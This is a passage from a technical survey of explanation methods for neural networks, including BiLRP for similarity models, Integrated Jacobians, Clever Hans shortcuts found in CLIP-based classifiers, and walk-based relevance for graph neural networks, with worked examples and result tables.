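| UFI (faces, 605 people) | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.19 |
| LFW (faces, 61 people) | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Sphaera (book illustrations, 111 classes) | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

Layer 17 was best on all three. The explanations for the book illustrations had also narrowed to a few lines, yet accuracy there fell by only two points. A narrow explanation was a useful warning, but it did not predict how much accuracy would drop.

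Another experiment examined invariance, meaning that a model represents an object similarly after it has moved or turned. The team divided the average similarity of nearby video frames by the average similarity of all frames. This ratio rose from 2.30 at layer 5 to 4.00 at layer 31, which looks like growing invariance. BiLRP connected the parts of a diver's body as it turned in the air, but for a footballer taking a corner kick, much of the relevance lay on the corner flag, which does not move. The ratio was high partly because the background stayed the same. The team did not edit out the flag and measure the ratio again, so the flag's contribution is uncertain.

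### One pair of astronomical tables

The book illustrations come from the Sphaera corpus, 358 scanned astronomy textbooks from the 15th to the 17th century. The books also contain numerical tables. Historians want to know which tables share content because this helps them trace how knowledge spread. Labelling the similarity of many large tables by hand would take experts too long.

Eberle and colleagues built a "bigram network" for the task. Its first part detects single digits and needed only a few hundred labelled examples. Fixed layers then detect pairs of neighbouring digits, from 00 to 99, and add up the detections over the page, so each table becomes a list of 100 numbers. The team compared this network with layer 17 of VGG-16 on two tables with identical content. In the bigram network, BiLRP connected the same numbers in both tables, even where they stood in different places. In VGG-16,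 BiLRP did not distinguish between different digit pairs, and some relevance lay on the table borders.

The team concludes that one pair of tables was enough to establish that the bigram network is better for this task. The pair does expose a fault in VGG-16, which responds to borders when it should compare numbers. But it can't show how often that fault matters, or that the bigram network is reliable. For example, the two tables are identical, so they can't reveal false matches. The bigram network discards the position of each digit pair, so it could not distinguish two different tables that contain the same digit pairs in another order.

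*Insightful analysis of historical sources at scales beyond human capabilities* (2023), a follow-up by five of the six authors and a new colleague, extended the automated analysis to the tables in the whole corpus. It used this analysis to study how the astronomy taught at European universities became more mathematical between 1472 and 1650.

### Text similarity in transformers

In *Explaining Text Similarity in Transformer Models*, Vasileiou and Eberle (2024) combined BiLRP with the CP-LRP rules for attention and LayerNorm. They repeated the digit test with words, training a version of BERT to count the nouns that two sentences share. The average cosine similarity between the explanation and the true matches, where 1 is perfect, was 0.81 for BiLRP and 0.62 for Hessian × Product, which uses uncorrected derivatives. Comparing the token representations directly, without a backward pass, gave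 0.67, which was better than Hessian × Product.

In a perturbation test on ordinary sentence pairs, they restored the words of one sentence in order of relevance and measured how quickly its representation approached that of the full sentence. BiLRP did best across the models and datasets tested. But they ranked the words by adding up each word's pair scores, so the test checks only that ranking and not the scores of individual pairs.

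They also summed the relevance by part of speech over 1,379 sentence pairs. In a BERT model that averages its token representations, the strongest match was between the markers that end the two sentences, which carry no meaning. The model's scores correlated only 0.47 with human ratings. In SBERT, a version trained for similarity, that match was much weaker, and matches between nouns and between nouns and verbs dominated. Its scores correlated 0.85 with human ratings.

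A multilingual BERT did far worse when one sentence was in English and the other in another language. BiLRP assigned less relevance to matching nouns and verbs in English-German pairs than in English-only pairs, which suggests that the model often fails to connect translations. On biomedical sentences, BERT and SBERT mostly matched identical or related words, such as "cancer" with "cancer". That works for similar sentences, but all the models tested overrated the similarity of dissimilar ones.

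For a representation with 768 entries, one explanation took about two minutes on an older 12 GB graphics card. The LRP scores for a sentence can be stored and reused, which helps when comparing one query with many documents.

### Clever Hans effects in unsupervised models

Many image classifiers are now made by adding a small component to a large model that learned its representations without task labels, and they can inherit that model's shortcuts. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024), Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, including corresponding authors Müller and Montavon, used BiLRP to look for such shortcuts.

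They first examined PubMedCLIP, a model for medical images. A classifier built on it to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays had an accuracy of 88.6%, averaged over the two classes. The X-rays came from two collections, and on the more varied one, accuracy was only 75.2%, with 40% of the negative images (only 10 of 25) wrongly classified as positive. BiLRP traced the similarity of COVID-positive images to written annotations on the scans. But every positive image came from this collection, so its other traits may also have contributed to the errors. *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models*, an article from BIFOLD, the Berlin institute behind the study, traces the reliance on text to CLIP, the general image model from which PubMedCLIP was developed.

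The evidence for CLIP itself is stronger because the team changed both the images and the model. In pairs of garbage truck pictures, BiLRP connected the logo in the corner of one picture to the same logo in the other. The team therefore added the logo to every truck picture, so that it no longer indicated the type of truck. For fish, the relevance lay on people in the pictures, so the team kept only pictures with people and rebalanced the classes. The table gives the accuracy in percent.

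| Model | Trucks | Trucks, logo on all | Fish | Fish, all with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0 | 80.5 | 86.5 | 83.8 |
| CLIP without text features | 85.2 | 85.0 | not tested | not tested |
| SimCLR | 74.8 | 74.5 | 82.2 | 78.6 |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2 | 80.2 | 83.1 | 75.6 |
| Supervised network | 83.8 | 83.2 | 86.2 | 84.2 |

Removing the early-layer features that responded most to text almost eliminated CLIP's loss. SimCLR and Barlow Twins, which learn by matching different crops of the same picture, did not use the logo but lost more on the fish. Kauffmann and colleagues attribute this to the cropping, since a person in the middle of a picture is often enough to match two crops. The shortcuts therefore depended on the training method as well as the data.

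The same study used ordinary LRP on models that detect manufacturing defects. One simple detector relied on fine-grained image noise. When the team switched to a better resizing method that smooths this noise away, the detector missed 26% of defects, up from 4%. Blurring the detector's inputs restored most of its performance.

### Integrated Jacobians

The main rival to BiLRP for text comes from Stuttgart. Möller, Nikolaev and Padó (2023), in *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders*, extended Integrated Gradients to models with two inputs. Their method starts from an uninformative reference for each input, r and r′, such as a row of padding tokens, and moves in N steps to the real input. At each step it computes the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of every representation entry with respect to every input feature. With J and J′ as the averages over the steps, the pair scores are

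Rᵢᵢ′ = (x − r)ᵢ · (JᵀJ′)ᵢᵢ′ · (x′ − r′)ᵢ′

With enough steps, the relevances of the feature pairs sum to y(x, x′) − y(r, x′) − y(x, r′) + y(r, r′). This equals the similarity score y(x, x′) if every comparison with a reference gives zero.

Ordinary text encoders don't meet that condition. Möller and colleagues shifted the representations so that the reference became zero, replaced cosine similarity with a dot product, and retrained the model. Their best adjusted model lost 1.7 points of correlation with human ratings. *Approximate Attributions for Off-the-Shelf Siamese Transformers* (Moeller, Nikolaev and Padó, 2024) avoided the retraining by accepting an approximate sum, and found that the models mostly ignore negation. *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions* (Moeller, Tilli and colleagues, 2024) then applied the approximate version to images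 and captions.

Integrated Jacobians and BiLRP are closely related. In the linear example, with zero as the reference, integrated Jacobians also gives 3, 1, 6 and 4. In a rectifier network without biases, the derivatives stay the same from zero to the input, so averaging them changes nothing and the result is Hessian × Product. The methods differ more in transformers, where integrated Jacobians averages derivatives and BiLRP changes the propagation rules.

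The survey *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (Opitz, Möller and colleagues, 2025), co-written by the inventor of integrated Jacobians, states that both methods require two backward passes per representation entry. Integrated Jacobians must repeat these passes at every step, and the number of steps needed varies widely. In one model, 50 steps were enough to explain the score in terms of the activations at layer 9 with an error of about 0.005, but 2,500 were too few for the layers closest to the input.

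In their survey, Opitz and colleagues recommend BiLRP for users who want to leave the model unchanged, and the exact version of integrated Jacobians for those who need a measure of how trustworthy an explanation is. That measure is only the gap between the sum of the scores and the prediction. As with conservation in LRP, a correct sum does not show that the scores are divided correctly among the feature pairs. Opitz and colleagues acknowledge that no method is guaranteed to be faithful and suggest treating each as a separate piece of evidence. They leave a closer comparison of the explanations to future work.

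*Explaining Similarity in Vision–Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* (Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) introduces FIxLIP, a newer method that tests pairs by masking parts of the inputs. FIxLIP computes CLIP's score for up to two million combinations of masked images and captions, then fits scores for single tokens and for all pairs, including pairs within one input. In the paper's test with four objects in one image, where each word should connect to its own object, the CLIP version of integrated Jacobians scored 0.92 and FIxLIP scored between 0.81 and 0.86. Methods for single features scored at most 0.37, and chance was 0.25.

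Integrated Jacobians did poorly when Baniecki and colleagues inserted or deleted tokens in order of importance. They think this is because the method does not score single tokens or pairs within one input. BiLRP does not score these either, so it may have the same weakness, but they did not test it. The insertion and deletion test also favours FIxLIP, which they fitted to similarly masked inputs.

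### Reading a table of pairs

Two images of 128 × 128 pixels have about 268 million pairs of pixels. Eberle and colleagues add up the scores within patches of 8 × 8 pixels, which leaves 65,536 pairs of patches and does not change the total score. They then set small scores to zero, cap large ones, and draw the rest as lines between the images, with an exponent that controls how strongly the largest scores stand out. They chose these settings for each dataset and warn that a high exponent can hide contributions spread over many features. For example, a shortcut that uses the whole background could disappear from the visualization.

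Listing only the top pairs is also risky. In the best model of Möller and colleagues, the top 5% of token pairs summed to 77% of the score on average, but with a standard deviation of 133 percentage points. Getting reliably close to the score took at least 78% of all pairs. Baniecki and colleagues compute only pairs among the 72 tokens with the highest individual scores, which reduces the number of pairs from 25,425 to 2,556. This could discard tokens that matter only in combination.

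Moeller and colleagues let the user select a phrase in the caption and add up its scores for each part of the image. The result is an ordinary heatmap showing which part of the image matches the selected phrase, such as "hot dog". This is probably the most practical option for a single comparison, while totals by part of speech suit a collection of texts.

Even the full table has no entry for three features that act together. In one example from Möller and colleagues, a model matches "not" and "good" in one sentence with "bad" in the other. The table can only divide this match between the pairs "not"–"bad" and "good"–"bad", although neither "not" nor "good" means "bad" on its own.

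## Graph networks: relevance for walks

Each layer of a graph neural network has two steps. In the aggregate step, every node adds up its neighbours' features and, through a self-connection, its own. In the combine step, a small neural network turns each total into new features. After the last layer, a readout function turns the features of all the nodes into a prediction.

In a graph convolutional network (GCN), a simple and common type, one layer computes

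Z = ΛH, then H′ = ρ(ZW)

where H holds the features of all the nodes, Λ the strengths of the connections and W the weights, and ρ sets negative values to zero.

### Why the graph needs a higher-order expansion

Suppose a two-layer graph network runs on three nodes in a row, A–B–C, with self-connections and with every initial feature and weight equal to 1. After the first layer, the nodes hold 2, 3 and 2, since B has two neighbours and the others have one. After the second, they hold 5, 7 and 5. The readout adds these to give an output of 17.

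The connections enter at both layers, so doubling their strength quadruples the output. Gradient × Input scores for the connections would therefore sum to 34, counting the output twice, as happens with a product of two numbers. Schnake and colleagues avoid this by using a Taylor expansion whose order equals the number of layers. In a rectifier network without biases, the terms of all other orders vanish as the reference graph's connections shrink towards zero. The remaining terms sum to the output, and each belongs to a group of connections, one from each layer.

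The team splits these terms further into walks. A walk consists of one node at the input and one after each layer, each connected to the next. The self-connections allow a walk to stay at the same node. The example has 17 walks, from A–A–A to C–C–C. Each is worth 1, and 15 of them touch B.

Adding up the relevance of the walks by starting node gives A, B and C scores of 5, 7 and 5. These totals are correct, but they poorly predict the effect of removing nodes.

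| Nodes kept | Actual output | Sum of walks inside | Sum of node scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 17 | 17 | 17 |
| A, B | 8 | 8 | 12 |
| A, C | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 7 |

Node scores fail here because most of A's score of 5 depends on B. The sum of the walks matches the output exactly because every neuron in the example stays active. In a real network, removing a node can switch neurons on or off elsewhere, so the sum is only an estimate.

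### Following one node per layer

GNN-LRP computes a walk's relevance by running LRP backward and keeping only the relevance that passes through the chosen node at each layer. For a GCN, neuron j of node J receives

R(j, K, L, …) = Σₖ ( λ(J,K) · hⱼ · ŵⱼₖ / Σᵢ λ(I,K) · hᵢ · ŵᵢₖ ) · R(k, L, …)

Here k runs over the neurons of node K, and i over the neurons of every node I. λ(J,K) is the strength of the connection between J and K, h is an activation, and ŵ is the weight after the γ-rule has increased its positive part. GNN-LRP keeps the relevance of each walk separate by leaving out the sum over nodes K that ordinary LRP would include.

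For the walk A–B–C, the calculation starts with C's value of 5 in the top layer. This is the sum of B's 3 and C's own 2 in the layer below, so B receives 3. B's 3 is the sum of 1 each from A, B and C, so A receives 1.

When γ is zero, the method becomes GNN-GI, a nested form of Gradient × Input that the team uses as a baseline. The code runs one forward and one backward pass for each walk and detaches every node outside it.

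### Node-flipping tests

Schnake and colleagues adapted the perturbation test to graphs. In the activation task, they start from an empty graph and add the nodes that should raise the output fastest. In the pruning task, they remove the nodes that should change the output least. Each step requires predicting the effect of a whole set of nodes, which GNN-LRP does by adding up the relevance of the walks inside the set.

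They compared it with node scores from a method by Phillip Pope and others, and with GNNExplainer, which searches for a mask that keeps the connections most important to the prediction. The models included SchNet, which predicts properties of molecules, and VGG-16, which they treated as a graph of neighbouring image positions. Higher values are better for activation, and lower values are better for pruning.

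| Model and task | Node scores (LRP) | GNNExplainer | GNN-LRP | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic graphs (GIN), activation | 3.60 | 3.81 | 3.92 | 1.39 |
| Synthetic graphs (GIN), pruning | 3.20 | 3.05 | 2.85 | 4.89 |
| Sentiment trees, activation | 19.58 | 20.23 | 20.05 | 15.27 |
| Sentiment trees, pruning | 21.16 | 20.37 | 20.12 | 22.89 |
| SchNet, energy, activation | 10.39 | 10.41 | 10.47 | 8.00 |
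| SchNet, energy, pruning | 5.44 | 5.43 | 5.39 | 7.97 |
| SchNet, dipole moment, activation | 0.87 | 1.01 | 1.09 | 0.38 |
| SchNet, dipole moment, pruning | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.61 |
| VGG-16, activation | 13.18 | not tested | 14.04 | 7.90 |
| VGG-16, pruning | 6.67 | not tested | 6.05 | 11.47 |

GNN-LRP did best in 13 of 14 comparisons, including those for two more models on the synthetic graphs. The exception was activation on the sentiment trees, where GNNExplainer led 20.23 to 20.05. GNN-LRP's lead was less than 1% on molecular energy but larger on the dipole moment, which measures how unevenly a molecule's charge is spread. The team suggests that the dipole moment depends more on interactions between distant atoms.

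Walks account for only part of the improvement. In the activation task on VGG-16, node scores from Gradient × Input reached 9.46. Switching to walks (GNN-GI) raised this to 12.03, switching to LRP's rules instead raised it to 13.18, and making both changes raised it to 14.04. For an image network this deep, the noise reduction from LRP's rules helped more than scoring walks.

The test also suits methods whose scores add up to the output, which GNNExplainer's scores were not designed to do. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (He, Rafiey and colleagues, 2025) shows that GNNExplainer largely follows the sign of each connection's gradient. In a one-layer linear network, it keeps the connections that support the prediction and gives both opposing and irrelevant connections a score of zero.

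He, Rafiey and colleagues also point out that comparisons of graph explainers have had mixed results. Simple gradient maps often beat more elaborate methods, and on some datasets existing methods struggled to do better than randomly chosen connections. A good result on a few models is therefore weak evidence that an explainer will do well on others.

### Bonds, names and a dumbbell

Schnake and colleagues trained SchNet on 110,000 small molecules and explained its energy predictions for 1,000. They defined energy so that molecules that are harder to break apart have higher values. Average bond relevance rose from single to double to triple bonds, as chemists would expect. SchNet receives only atom types and distances, so it learned the difference between bond types from the data.

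For the dipole moment, relevance was concentrated towards the positive and negative ends of the molecule. In paracetamol, walks along one connection marked the two poles, while walks along three connections appeared to dampen their contribution.

In the sentiment model, each sentence is a tree of grammatically linked words. The model handled "like" correctly after "didn't", while a simpler model without connections counted it as positive. But the graph model also treated "Hugh Grant" as positive evidence and "Sandra Bullock" as negative. Averaging walks over the whole dataset exposed another bias, towards the name "lewis", without the need to inspect individual sentences. Swapping the names and rerunning the model would test these biases directly.

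VGG-16 has a known Clever Hans strategy of recognising dumbbells partly by the arm that holds them. A heatmap can show relevance on both, but not whether the network combines them. In the picture the team examined, walks in the third and fourth blocks of layers stayed within either the arm or the dumbbell. In the fifth block, they converged near the wrist, which suggests that the network had merged the two into one "dumbbell-arm" concept. A single picture doesn't show how often the network does this.

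### Scoring a subgraph without listing its walks

The method's main weakness is the amount of computation it requires. If every node connects to every other, a graph with M nodes and L layers has M^(L+1) walks. For 20 atoms, that is 160,000 walks with three layers and 1.28 billion with six.

Often, though, the user only wants the total relevance of a group of nodes, such as a chemical group in a molecule. *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing* (Xiong, Schnake and colleagues, 2022), which Müller co-wrote, shows how to compute this total in one backward pass. At each layer, the method adds up the relevance arriving at each node in the group and discards whatever leaves the group.

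For the group {A, B} in the example, the pass runs as follows:

1. At the top, A holds 5 and B holds 7. The pass discards C's 5.
2. One layer down, A receives 2 + 2 = 4 and B receives 3 + 3 = 6. The pass discards the 2 that B would send to C.
3. At the input, A and B receive 4 each, and the pass discards another 2 for C.

The total is 8, the same as we get by listing the eight walks. Adding up the relevance at each node before moving on takes less computation, because walks that meet at a node share the rest of the calculation. The amount of computation now grows in proportion to the number of layers. The table gives the times for groups of five nodes.

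| Data and depth | Listing every walk | One backward pass |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic graphs, 3 layers | 0.22 s | 0.004 s |
| Synthetic graphs, 5 layers | 6.1 s | 0.006 s |
| Synthetic graphs, 7 layers | 142 s | 0.010 s |
| Sentiment trees, 3 layers | 316 s | 0.030 s |

In a model that predicts whether a molecule causes mutations, the method gave a high joint score to a nitro group (NO₂) and the carbon ring next to it. Laboratory studies also link this combination to mutations. Scoring atoms individually had spread the relevance across them as if each contributed separately.

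Xiong and colleagues also generalised the subgraph score to include walks that leave the group. They multiply a walk's relevance by a number α between 0 and 1 for each position outside the group, and leave out walks that never visit the group. For {A, B}, α = 0 gives 8, the output that the two nodes produce alone. With α = 1 the score is 16, the amount the output falls when both nodes are removed. With α = 0.5 it is 8 + 5 × 0.5 + 3 × 0.25 = 11.25.

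The best α depended on the task. With α tuned for each method, the new scores beat three baselines in six of eight node-flipping comparisons. The team had no procedure for choosing α in advance, so users can't count on the same advantage.

### Searching for the most relevant walks

A subgraph score requires the user to pick a group first. In *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks*, Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2023) instead search for the strongest walks. They adapt a standard method for finding the most likely path through a chain of random events. The search works backward from the output and stores only the best continuation from each point, so it doesn't have to list every walk.

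The search is exact for paths through individual neurons because the relevance of each path is a simple product. Walks through nodes are harder to search because the relevance of each walk is a sum over many neuron paths, and the best continuation of a walk can depend on its earlier steps.

Suppose a node has two neurons, u and v. Neuron u holds 3, with 1 from each of three neighbours, and v holds 2, all from a fourth neighbour. One continuation, P, uses only u, and another, Q, uses only v. P has the higher total, 3 to 2, but each complete walk through P has relevance 1, while the walk from the fourth neighbour through Q has relevance 2. A search that stores only P therefore misses the most relevant walk.

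The team's node-level search carries this risk. It works well if the neurons of a node distribute their relevance similarly, which the team found they mostly do with the γ-rule. Accuracy was generally good for γ of at least 0.2 but low for γ = 0, and the search has no theoretical guarantee.

On small synthetic graphs, finding the top walk took 0.003 seconds, compared with 15.9 seconds for scoring every walk. For a simulated epidemic among 1,000 people, with a four-layer network, the search took 0.14 seconds. Scoring every walk would have taken over 100 billion seconds, or more than 3,000 years. Finding more walks takes longer, and the top 1,000 in the epidemic took 86 seconds.

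The epidemic experiment also had known answers, because the simulation recorded who infected whom. The network predicted infections almost as accurately as the simulation's randomness allowed, so it had probably learned the real routes. The true chain of infection was among the five highest-scoring walks in about 94% of cases. Chains pieced together from scores for single connections did clearly worse.

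He, Rafiey and colleagues proposed a search that keeps the neurons separate until the last step instead of averaging over them. In their own infection test, it found 99.07% of the true paths, compared with 91.12% for the search by Xiong's team, and both took about eight seconds. However, both searches used plain gradients, which correspond to γ = 0, the setting in which Xiong's team had already found its own search inaccurate. The gap may be smaller with the γ-rule.

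They describe their algorithm as exact, but it also stores only one continuation per node, so it would miss the best walk in the example with u and v. Their result does not cover networks with skip connections, which pass features directly to later layers. The search by Xiong's team needs a propagation rule that works one layer at a time, and not every graph network has one.

### From walks to logical statements

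Even a short list of walks can be hard to read, and users often have a simpler question, such as whether a word matters without its neighbour. Schnake, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Symbolic XAI*, a further paper with Müller, answer such questions by grouping walks according to the set of nodes they visit. The example's 17 walks fall into six sets:

| Nodes visited | A only | B only | C only | A and B | B and C | A, B and C |
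|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 2 |

The relevance of a logical statement, or query, is then the sum of the relevances of the sets for which it is true. "A and C" has a relevance of 2, "A and not C" has 1 + 6 = 7, and "not C" has 1 + 1 + 6 = 8, which is again the output without C. The same framework can use perturbations instead of walks. The relevance of the set of just A and B is then the output of the two nodes together minus the output of each by itself, 8 − 1 − 1 = 6.

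The team also applied the framework to transformers, with words or image regions in place of nodes. In the sentence "That was not bad", ordinary LRP assigned high relevance to both "not" and "bad". The queries showed that neither word had much relevance without the other.

For 36 film-review sentences of the form "A but B", such as "Strange it is, but delightfully so," the team ran an automatic search for the query that best matched the full set of scores. The best query usually combined the presence of words after "but" with the absence of words before it. The team concluded that the model ignores the first part. As a check, they gave the model only the second part of 410 such sentences, and its accuracy fell only from 84.63% to 84.39%. But they had defined these sentences so that the second part carries the correct sentiment. A model that uses both parts could therefore also do well on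 the second part alone, so the check supports their conclusion less than it seems to.

In the face experiments, which used a model that recognises facial expressions, the mouth without the eyes mattered more for a happy face, and the eyes without the mouth for a sad one. As a better check, the team painted over the mouth or the eyes and ran the model again. The model's new output correlated with the relevance of "not mouth" or "not eyes" calculated from the original picture.

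They examined a SchNet simulation of malondialdehyde, a small molecule in which a hydrogen atom moves from one oxygen atom to another. The relevance of "oxygen and hydrogen" closely followed the Lennard-Jones potential, a standard formula for the energy between two atoms at a given distance, but the relevance of either oxygen atom alone did not. So a heatmap of single atoms would have missed the interaction that drives the reaction.

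Computation is again a problem with queries, because the number of possible sets doubles with every feature. A sentence of 20 words has over a million. For the automatic search, the team considers only sets of up to four features, which leaves 6,195. It also limits the length of the queries and requires each group of words to be consecutive. The search could therefore miss a pattern that depends on five words, or on scattered words that have to be grouped together.
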